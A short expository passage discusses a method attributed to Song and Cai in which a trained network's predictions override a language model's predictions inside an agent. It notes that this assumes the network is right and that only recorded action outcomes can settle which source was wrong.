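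The system also has to assume which source is right. A disagreement shows that at least one prediction is wrong, but not which one, and Song and Cai use the network's prediction to correct the language model's. This made sense in their experiments because the network had learned from accurate records of the same kind of task. If the environment changed, the network's knowledge could be outdated, and it would then push the language model away from a correct prediction. Only the result of an action can settle such a disagreement, so an agent that may need to correct either source has to record how each one's predictions turned out.
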